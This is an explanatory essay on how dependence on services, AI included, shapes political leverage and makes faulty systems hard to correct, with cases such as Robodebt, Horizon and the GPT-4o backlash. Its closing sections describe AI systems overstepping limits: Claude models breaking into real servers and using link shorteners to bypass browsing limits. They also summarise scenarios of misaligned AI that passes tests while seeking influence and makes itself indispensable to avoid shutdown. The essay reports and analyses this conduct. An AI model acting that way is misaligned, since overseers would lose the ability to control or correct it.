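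The votes that mayors lost seem to have gone to their challengers. Requests fell only among people who had talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign, and so were the most likely to have a standing arrangement. Requests for things other than water also fell. Cistern owners reported better health and less depression, which may be why they needed fewer other favours.

The mayors could find out as much about these families as before, so d had not changed, but the mayors had less to threaten them with. Other explanations fit less well. People with cisterns didn't think their mayor was less honest or competent. Politicians visited them as often as they visited their neighbours, which isn't surprising, since the experiment built an average of only 14 cisterns in municipalities of 49,000 people.

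The voting result is less certain than the fall in requests. It covers 21 municipalities, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger than ten points. A government programme also gave cisterns to many families in the comparison group, where 20 per cent had one by late 2012. This would tend to hide some of the effect. Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom independently reproduced the main findings in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*.

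### Owning a service and having access to it

The cistern gave a family more water and more political freedom, because it collected rain from their own roof and nobody could cut off the supply. A free pipe from the mayor's reservoir might have supplied more water than the cistern, but the mayor could have shut it off.

A girl might learn algebra from an AI model that runs on her family's laptop, or from the ministry's AI tutor, which needs a login. If her father joins a march, the ministry can suspend the login, but it can't turn off the model on the laptop. The ministry's tutor may well be better, with newer software and her school records to work from. The family's loss, L, is then the difference between the two tutors, and even a mediocre one at home can be enough to make the threat ineffective.

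Some services are hard to own. A model on a laptop can explain a patient's symptoms, but it can't issue a prescription that a pharmacy will accept, and a tax assistant is useless if the government's website rejects the return. The Brazilian cisterns had a similar limit, because families in dry areas also used them to store water from delivery trucks, and whoever controlled the trucks still had some power over those families. A legal right to a service can also protect people who can't own it, if courts enforce the right against the government.

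### When people learn what the system is for

A threat deters only people who know about it, but news of it may turn others against the whole system. Chen and Zhan measured this reaction in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), using a spring 2023 survey of 2,133 internet users in China, most of them young. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state collects data on citizens' daily lives, that it has used surveillance against dissenters, or both. One example of repression was the use of health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money.

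| Form of surveillance | Average support, from 1 to 4 | Fall in support among people who read about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.3 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phones' locations | About 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | About 2.2 | 12.6% |

People objected most to systems that follow an individual, and an AI service that remembers its users' questions is closer to those systems than to the ones people objected to least. Communist Party members were fairly relaxed about monitoring but reacted strongly to news of repression, perhaps because they knew that repression could happen to them.

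These declines are modest, and even people who knew the worst still supported street cameras on average. The experiment may understate the effect, because the Henan scandal had made national news and many people in the comparison group probably remembered it. But the experiment measured opinions, and dislike alone doesn't lower L, because a person can hate a system and still use it to collect her pension.

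But anger can raise g. If the woman in the earlier example hears that the provider has cut off a sick neighbour, marching may become worth $130 to her instead of $50. Her expected loss is still $120, so she marches even though the provider will probably find out.

A provider could try to avoid this by disguising punishment as an ordinary delay, but a critic who thinks she has been unlucky has no reason to change her behaviour, and neither do her friends. Private warnings would deter people better, but while party workers can hint at a threat in person and deny it later, someone warned by phone can take a screenshot. Depositors in Zhengzhou showed reporters their red codes, and the family of five saw theirs turn green again on the day coverage peaked.

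Errors also weaken the threat, just as punishing innocent people did in the earlier model of revolt. If obedient people have a chance e of losing the service anyway, the condition becomes (d − e)L > g. With d at 0.6 and e at 0.4, marching adds only $40 to the woman's expected loss, so she marches. A government that wanted to rule through an AI service would have to run it well for everyone who stayed in line.

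A few errors could help the government, though. If the app crashes for one family the day after their son goes to a march, the neighbours may decide that somebody was watching. The rumour raises their estimate of d without the government having to watch anyone, but it lasts only until the app starts crashing for families who stayed at home.

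## How companies turn users into political defenders

A government can threaten to withdraw a service to keep people quiet, but a company facing new regulation wants its users to speak up. They may do so without any threat, because a regulator who restricts a service they like and rely on seems to be taking something away from them. The political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call this advantage "platform power" in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*

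### Customers as allies

Politicians are more afraid of annoying voters who use Google or Facebook every day than of the companies leaving. Companies have long lobbied, donated, and warned that a new rule would make them close a factory. That warning would be weak coming from Google or Facebook, which employ relatively few people and wouldn't abandon a large market over one rule. Culpepper and Thelen argue that the fear of annoying users works mostly in advance, so politicians may never propose a rule that would upset Amazon's customers. This makes platform power hard to measure, because there can be many reasons why nobody proposed a bill.

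For users to defend a company politically, they must both like its service and find it hard to replace. People depend on their electricity company but few love it, and they want the state to hold its prices down. People love Lego but can easily live without it. Amazon meets both conditions for its customers, and an AI assistant that does a shopkeeper's accounts and patiently answers her questions could easily meet them too.

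Suppose a company offers shopkeepers an AI bookkeeper free for a year. By the end of the year, one shopkeeper has grown fond of it and stopped keeping her own accounts. A regulator then finds that it miscalculates sales tax and proposes suspending it for three months. The company shows shopkeepers a message with a button that sends a complaint to their member of parliament. She and thousands of others press it, even though the bookkeeper may be getting their own taxes wrong, and the minister orders a study instead of a suspension.

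Any of these steps could fail. She might leave when the free year ends, or use the assistant daily without caring who makes it. She might also be angrier about the tax errors than about the suspension. Culpepper and Thelen expect users to desert a company when their interests visibly clash with its own. This happened in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big technology firms. The European Parliament was then working on a privacy law that hardly anyone had noticed, and the outrage helped strengthen it.

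Users may also start to think as citizens instead of customers. When Uber came to Denmark, taxi companies and unions accused its drivers of evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The largest union commissioned comic videos about a driver called Poul Uberman, whose mother-in-law in a nursing home points out what his new job is doing to public services. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017.

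Where users vote also matters. Airbnb's customers are mostly visitors, so they can't vote against a mayor who restricts holiday lets, while Uber's passengers often live in the city that regulates it. Courts and independent regulators have less to fear from either group. Culpepper and Thelen base all this on a few famous disputes, which illustrate the theory but can't show how often it holds.

### Uber's campaign in New York

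In July 2015 New York's city council was considering a bill to restrict new licences for hire cars while the city studied their effects, until the end of August 2016 at the latest. The number of licensed black cars had grown from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months, according to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*. Uber had two million members in the city and was gaining 25,000 a week, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015).

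On 16 July Uber added a tab to its app called "De Blasio's Uber", after the mayor, Bill de Blasio. Users who opened it saw almost no available cars (Fortune, 2015) and a request to email the mayor and the council. Quartz reported that the company also offered free rides to protests and recruited celebrities. The state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, took its side. Six days after the tab appeared, the city dropped the cap for the time being and agreed to a four-month study instead, which Kokalitcheva (2015) called "a sort of compromise" in *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*.

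The timing suggests that users helped, but Uber also used other tactics. It said the cap would eliminate 10,000 jobs and claimed in television advertisements that it would hurt people who weren't white. The year before, some of Uber's consultants had run a similar campaign against de Blasio on behalf of charter schools, which had no app with two million users, and he had backed down then too.

Uber's victory lasted three years. In August 2018 the council voted to freeze most new hire-car licences for a year, de Blasio signed the bill, and the city later extended the freeze. Uber had again asked its users to object, but by then drivers' pay had fallen and several drivers had killed themselves, so New Yorkers were arguing about livelihoods as well as waiting times. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's distinction between customers and citizens. The delay still helped Uber, because the freeze applied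 only to new licences and tens of thousands of cars had joined the city's fleet since 2015.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

TikTok tried the same tactic on a much larger scale, and it went badly. In March 2024 the US Congress was considering a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to the American market. On 7 March TikTok sent users an alert about a "TikTok shutdown". The alert opened a page that asked for their zip code and gave them a link to call their member of Congress, CBS News reported in *TikTok told users to contact their representatives*. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that some users said they couldn't get past the message without calling or restarting the app, though TikTok said they could close it.

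Fortune (2024) reported that some offices turned off their phones because so many people called. But the bill's supporters said the calls proved their point, since TikTok, a Chinese-owned company, had just directed huge numbers of Americans to pressure their government. A House committee approved the bill unanimously that same day. The full House passed it on 13 March by 352 votes to 65, and President Biden signed a version of it in April. In May, members of the House China Select Committee (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether TikTok's messages had broken the law, partly because children had received them.

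TikTok claimed 170 million American users, 85 times as many as Uber had in New York, so a lack of users can't explain why its campaign failed. Users' calls to Congress demonstrated the very influence over Americans that members were worried about, whereas Uber's campaign didn't add to New York politicians' worries about traffic. An AI company accused of having too much influence over its users would have the same problem if it asked them to lobby for it.

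Yet TikTok's users kept their app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went offline on the night of 18 January. It returned the next day with a notice thanking Donald Trump, who was about to become president again. Trump had spoken of a "warm spot" for TikTok, which he linked to his support among young voters. He then postponed enforcement several times, until ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026 and kept just under a fifth of it.

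Congress got a change of ownership a year late, and users lost the service for less than a day. Their calls had failed to stop the law, but a president who wanted their support kept the app running. TikTok publicly credited him when its users were most relieved.

### GPT-4o, the model people wanted back

The best-known case of users defending an AI model involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and made the default in ChatGPT. These users were resisting OpenAI itself, so the case shows what people attached to a model can do without a company organising them.

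On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, so the company released it. After public complaints, OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

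A company that trains models on users' approval, and then treats that approval as a reason to release them, will tend to produce models that people would miss, even if nobody at the company is thinking about politics.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, with no transition period. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models. OpenAI had also recently admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

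In the week after GPT-5's release, 11.3 per cent of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum complained about GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and he said they would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported.

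Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest against OpenAI's removal of a model. About 13 per cent mentioned reliance on the model, mostly for work, and 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to it. One creative professional described its removal as losing a business partner, and another user mourned a "digital friend". Users' rights came up in 27.7 per cent of posts that complained about losing a choice and 14.9 per cent of the others. This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model made the protest more political, though people who write about losing a choice may already be inclined to write about rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

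Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from X, Reddit and YouTube in the first two days after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito concludes that once people are attached to a model, a company has less time and freedom to make it safer. That is plausible, but these users were reacting to a replacement, and nobody had told them that the old model was dangerous.

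The protesters were defending a flawed version of GPT-4o, but not the worst one. Users had helped to get rid of the sycophantic update, which was obviously strange and lasted only a few days. They had lived with the model's subtler weaknesses for over a year, and many had come to enjoy its warmth, which may have been hard to separate from those weaknesses. OpenAI hadn't presented the August replacement as a safety decision, so the protesters didn't overturn one, but they did keep a model with known faults in use for another six months.

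On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was also facing eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

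The protesters said two weeks' notice wasn't enough. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. Others tried to build their own versions of the model, but this time OpenAI didn't give in.

The 0.1 per cent figure understates the model's following, because only paying customers could choose it. But if ChatGPT still had the 700 million weekly users it had in August, 0.1 per cent would be about 700,000 people, over thirty times the number who signed the petition. Most people who still used the model every day therefore did little in public to save it.

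OpenAI had made the loss of GPT-4o easier to bear by giving users something similar. It says the protesters' complaints in August 2025 directly shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If users love the trait that makes a model unsafe, a company that copies that trait into later models to keep them happy may still have the safety problem after it retires the original.

The protesters were also weak because their only power over OpenAI was to cancel their subscriptions, and the company held the only copies of the model. In October 2026 some were still campaigning, now asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the files needed to run it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Developers can still use GPT-4o through a separate service, but OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027, Digital Matters reports in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

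If a regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw a popular model, the company could run a much stronger campaign than Uber or TikTok did. Like them, it could show every user a message in its app, but in the middle of a conversation. It could then use the model to interview each user about what the model meant to them and write a personal letter to their representative. Politicians can ignore 50,000 copies of the same email more easily than 50,000 different, mostly true stories.

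### Offers to governments and whole populations

A low price helps a company gain users who may later defend its service. In August 2025, three AI companies offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, says the deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees.

| Company | Price per agency for the first year | Offer ended | Terms afterwards |
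|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum order |
| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage, with no minimum order |
| Google | $0.47 | 15 November 2026 | Extended again |

The original prices and dates come from Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). The later terms come from Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), and Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

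The new half-price deal is still a large discount, but it can cost agencies far more than the old $1 deal. For example, an agency whose use of OpenAI models would cost $2 million a year at the normal rate would have paid $1 under the old deal and would pay $1 million under the new one. Agencies also used to get the government's own AI platform, USAi, for free, but Will (2026) reported in September that they now have to pay for it, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

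These deals do fairly little to lock an agency in, because it has no minimum order to meet and can choose between competing suppliers. But leaving may be harder in practice if staff have spent a year building habits and procedures around one chatbot. Nobody has yet published figures on how many agencies cut back when the price went up.

Companies have made similar offers to the public. From November 2025 OpenAI gave people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, and Google offered many customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of its Gemini Pro plan. Companies also reach users through schools. Estonia agreed in 2025 to provide a version of ChatGPT to secondary school pupils and teachers, and El Salvador made a similar agreement for Grok.

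Users may feel less loyal to a company when the government chooses its service for them. A pupil whose school assigns a chatbot may see it much as she sees exam software, and a patient who uses DoctorSV may not know or care that Google supplies the AI. These users depend on a product they didn't choose, so they are more like an electricity company's customers than Amazon's. The ministry is more likely than they are to defend the supplier, because it signed the contract and would have to explain any failure.

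Mobilising the users of a free service doesn't always win a company the decision it wants. In 2015 Facebook offered Indians Free Basics, a free app with a limited set of internet services. Critics objected that Facebook would decide which services people could reach. The company spent $45 million on publicity and urged its users to support the app in a public consultation. India's telecoms regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and it ruled against the scheme in February 2016. The decision was up to a regulator rather than elected politicians, and Facebook's opponents had also organised a large campaign.

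### Using AI and still wanting limits on it

Americans use AI heavily but haven't become its political supporters. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

Voters also acted on their doubts on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

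These results count against the idea that people who use a company's product will support whatever the company wants, but they are a poor test of whether people would defend the product itself. A town that rejects a data centre avoids higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, and its residents can still use the same chatbot. Most of the people who would have benefited from the data centre live elsewhere and couldn't vote, the same problem Airbnb has with city governments. The poll asked about AI in general, and someone can want the industry to slow down but still be furious if a regulator switches off the assistant that does her accounts.

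Italy came closer to testing that in 2023, when its data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there over privacy concerns. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. The authority kept the block in place for about four weeks, until OpenAI had given users more information about their data and more control over it, and added an age check. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began, and few Italians relied on it yet.

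## How dependence can block the correction of a faulty or misaligned system

A regulator would find it much harder to block a system that pays pensions or books hospital appointments than to block a new chatbot, even if everyone agreed that the system was faulty. People's dependence on such a system can protect it from its critics even if no one threatens its users or asks them to protest.

Correcting a faulty or misaligned system takes five steps. Somebody has to detect the fault, others have to believe it exists, someone with authority has to decide to act, technicians have to switch the system off, and something has to replace it. People's reliance on a good service can weaken every step.

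### From noticing a fault to replacing the system

Imagine an AI system that decides disability claims. It is fast and usually right, but it wrongly rejects people with a few rare conditions.

Most claimants get their money within a day and have no reason to check the system's work. The people it rejects are scattered around the country, and each may assume they are ineligible. A caseworker who had seen thirty of their claims might have noticed a pattern, but the ministry has replaced its caseworkers with software.

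Even an operator with full records can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work but overlooked another set. It didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Nobody could read that much text by hand, but an operator who relies on a model to find its own faults may miss the ones that matter.

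For a fault to be corrected, somebody has to believe the complaint about it. If the system gets 99 claims in 100 right, an official who hears that it has made a mistake will tend to suspect the claimant. That is a fair guess about a single complaint, but a poor one when a hundred people with the same condition complain. Officials will only see that pattern if somebody puts the complaints together.

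The official who could stop the system knows that if she does, people will blame her for every late payment. If she leaves it running, she may have moved to another job before the harm is discovered.

Switching the system off may also stop other activities that depend on it. Pharmacies might use it to check who qualifies for free medicine, and landlords might use it to check whether a tenant can pay the rent. If a supplier runs the system on its own machines, the ministry may not be able to turn it off without the supplier's help.

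A ministry that shuts down a faulty system needs another way to do the work, and its ability to do so may have shrunk without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people invest less in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which can happen well before the AI is good enough. Students choose other careers and employers stop training beginners. By the time the ministry finds its first serious fault, the last caseworkers who could have done the job by hand may have retired.

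### What a shutdown would cost

Suppose a system serves 10 million people, who each value it at $50 a month. It has a fault that will take three months to repair. If the system keeps running in the meantime, there is a chance q of a severe failure that would cost $20 billion. Switching it off removes that risk but deprives people of the service, apart from the share f that human staff, paper records and rival providers can cover. Three months of the full service are worth $1.5 billion to users (10 million × $50 × 3), so stopping pays if

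q × $20 billion > (1 − f) × $1.5 billion

| Share covered by the fallback | Cost of stopping | Stopping pays if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $300 million | 1.5% |
| 50% | $750 million | 3.75% |
| 10% | $1.35 billion | 6.75% |

When there is little fallback capacity, leaving a dangerous system on can be sensible. If the risk of failure is 5 per cent, for example, the expected loss is $1 billion, less than the $1.35 billion that stopping the system would cost. If there was a mistake, it was letting the fallback capacity disappear years earlier.

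Dependence also makes disagreements about the risk of keeping the system running matter more. Suppose one expert puts that risk at 2 per cent and another at 10 per cent. If the fallback covers 80 per cent of the service, stopping the system is justified on either estimate, so the experts don't have to agree first. If it covers only 10 per cent, stopping is justified on the higher estimate but not on the lower one. Anyone who wants to keep the system running can then delay a shutdown just by prolonging the disagreement.

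A minister's own calculation is likely to lean even further towards leaving the system on. If she stops it, users lose the service that day and know she is responsible, whereas the failure may never happen or may happen under her successor. If she counts every dollar of the disruption but only a tenth of the cost of a failure, her threshold for stopping the system rises from 1.5 to 15 per cent with the better fallback. With the worse one it rises from 6.75 to 67.5 per cent, so she would leave the system on even if a disaster were more likely than not.

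The figures are invented, and the $50 average hides people for whom three months without the service could be fatal. The operator may also have a cheaper option, such as sending claims for the rare conditions to a human and leaving the rest alone, but that still requires someone who knows how to assess those claims.

### Robodebt

Several disasters caused by government software continued for years after people had noticed them. One began in July 2015, when Australia's government started using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

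A woman might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lose her job, and spend the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income during that time. The software would assume that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and bill her unless she could prove otherwise.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected roughly A$751 million, partly by deducting money from their later benefits and taking it from their bank accounts. Many documented deaths are connected with the debts.

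The scheme's problems did not go unnoticed. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department that ran it paused it to make improvements.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a senior public servant, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled an investigation into the scheme by the Ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against the government. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The commission also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet in 2015. It cleared four other people of corruption.

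A royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, had already concluded in 2023 that the government should have seen the problem in early 2017. According to the passage quoted by the Australian broadcaster SBS, the government instead chose to "double down" and attack the people who complained.

Some victims won their individual appeals. Beach notes that an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's victory did little to help others. Many victims were also poorly placed to fight. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes people who were often vulnerable and knew far less than the government about how it had calculated their debts. Their law firm agreed to be paid only if it won, and the judge thought the case would probably never have reached court otherwise.

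The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the method broke the law. The New Daily (2026) reported that the scheme has since cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt suggests that a service can be hard to correct even when it is unpopular. Switching it off cut nobody's pension, and the pause in 2017 had shown that the department could do it. But the government depended on it for money. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions how far public servants would go to please ministers "on a quest for savings". The victims depended on the department too, since the office that billed them also paid their benefits, which probably made it harder to complain.

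### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters run most branches as their own small businesses, and they had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Bugs caused some of these shortfalls. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and similar crimes in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

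Efforts to correct the system stalled because nobody with power would believe the victims. The Post Office told many of them that no one else was having trouble. English courts presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't, and a woman accused of stealing £20,000 from her own branch had no way to get that evidence from Fujitsu. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013, investigators hired by the Post Office reported software faults, and one of its lawyers warned that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell the courts about known bugs. The Post Office ended the investigators' work in 2015 and kept defending the system.

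Correction finally came from a lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters, which a High Court judge decided largely in their favour in 2019. Most of the convictions stood for several more years. In January 2024 a television drama about the case caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025, after its project to build a replacement had run years late and far over budget. Thousands of branches had to record pension payments, parcels and cash every day, and they had no other system for doing so. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an organisation that couldn't do without its system. But the Post Office could have stopped prosecuting people and kept using Horizon.

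### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 the Dutch tax authority demanded repayments from parents who had received childcare benefit. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay her full share of the childcare fees, might have to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Politicians wanted the authority to be tough, especially after news broke in 2013 that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits.

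A self-learning model helped select claims for inspection, using whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one factor. The software was only part of the problem, because officials also chose the harshest reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court supported them until October 2019.

The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost their jobs, homes or marriages. The authorities also took more than a thousand of their children into care, though it is not known how many would have stayed at home without the debt.

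In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised it to compensate one group of parents, but her managers set the advice aside. That August the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of some 230 families. Parents and their lawyer kept pursuing the case, with help from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and from two members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

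The parents depended on the benefit, much as people might come to depend on an AI service. When the payments stopped, some could no longer afford childcare and had to give up work, which left them with less money to fight the decision. Their dependence made it harder for them to get the system corrected, but it did not make them more satisfied with the system.

### Contentment or denial

| Case | One clear early warning | What forced correction | Delay |
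|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, 2014 | Court cases and new legal advice, 2019 | 5 years |
| Horizon | Press report on seven cases, 2009 | High Court judgment, 2019 | 10 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Lawyer's advice, 2017 | Parliamentary inquiry, 2020 | 3 years |

Official denial explains the delays in correcting Robodebt and Horizon much better than public contentment does. Australians were complaining loudly three years before Robodebt ended. Most British people had not followed the Horizon case until a television drama covered it, and Parliament acted within months of the broadcast. If they had been silent because they were happy with the Post Office, the drama would hardly have changed things so fast.

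Contentment may still have helped delay correction. The harm fell on minorities, while everyone else went on buying stamps and receiving the right benefits, so most voters had no personal reason to ask questions. In the Netherlands, many voters had wanted the government to be strict.

It can take years to learn whether officials lied or were just careless. In 2021 the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that anyone senior had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" should usually be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation. The royal commission then obtained evidence he had not seen and made its findings against Wilson and Withnell. An official who knows a scheme is unlawful can also keep the watchdogs from finding out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations,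 along with published algorithms and a body to audit automated decisions.

We can't infer from these cases how often dependence delays correction, because systems that officials repair quickly don't get public inquiries. The cases do suggest that officials will defend a bad system even when few people value it. A popular AI service would give them a better excuse, since they could truthfully say that stopping it would hurt millions. Its victims might also take longer to realise that something was wrong. Robodebt's victims received a bill, but a patient whose AI doctor never suggests the best treatment may not find out that the treatment existed.

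### When a helpful system has the wrong aims

Horizon and Robodebt had no aims of their own. Two well-known scenarios describe what might happen with AI systems that are very useful but misaligned. They can show how a failure might work, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two kinds of failure, one of which comes from training AI on whatever we can measure. A system that is supposed to reduce crime might reduce reports of crime instead, and an investment adviser might make clients feel wealthy rather than become so. The measurements keep improving, and although many people sense that something is wrong, they can't agree on what it is, so there is never a point when everyone can see that the systems need to be stopped. A country that slows down also falls behind the others.

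In the other failure Christiano describes, some AI systems come to seek influence. While humans are in charge, such a system gains the most influence by doing good work and passing every test, so it looks the same as a system with no such aim. Later, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack, several of these systems stop cooperating at once, and by then society can no longer run without them.

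*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a decision much like the one in the worked example. A fictional American company finds worrying but inconclusive signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, a committee votes to keep using the model. The model's successor wins the trust of officials and runs a booming economy, with new medicines and generous payments for people who have lost their jobs. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and the company shuts Agent-4 off and goes back to older models, which it can do because it still has them.

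A system that makes itself useful in order to keep power differs from one that people simply depend on. Most of the systems in the first failure Christiano describes don't resist being replaced, but people keep them because life without them has become too hard. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power.

The difference between a faulty system and a misaligned one affects how much evidence a good record provides. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her system is behaving well only to stay in use. It will behave perfectly for the next year either way, so after a flawless year she should still put the chance at 5 per cent, although she and her 10 million users will probably feel much safer. If her concern were ordinary faults, a flawless year would be real evidence against them, because bugs can appear whether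 or not people depend on the software.

A strategic system could also make itself harder to replace by giving reasonable advice. It might recommend closing the last office that handles claims on paper, on the grounds that the office costs $40 million a year and almost nobody uses it. An honest system might well recommend the same thing, so the advice wouldn't show that the system was acting strategically.

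Nobody has shown a misaligned AI system controlling a public service. After the recent incidents with Claude, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but said that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they had done. The incidents are evidence that capable models can act recklessly while pursuing a goal set by people, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would make itself indispensable to protect a goal of its own.

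### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Correction can be much quicker when few outsiders depend on what has to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed its browsing tool's limits with link-shortening services. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it told the White House and each agency.

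Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its researchers lost a realistic way to test their models. Customers could still use Claude as before, so they had no reason to object.

A popular product can also be withdrawn quickly if it is new. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a claimed weakness in their safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the government about the risk but withdrew both models from all users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The models had been public for only a few days, and customers had been working without them the week before.

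Companies have been more reluctant to stop their main business. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused or slowed some training and releases, and that "neither is stopping." Dependence could explain the difference, but there are other explanations. The faults in October were fairly minor, and disconnecting a test from the internet is simple. Anthropic may also have judged, correctly, that stopping everything would be out of proportion to the harm.

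### The case that dependence gets things fixed

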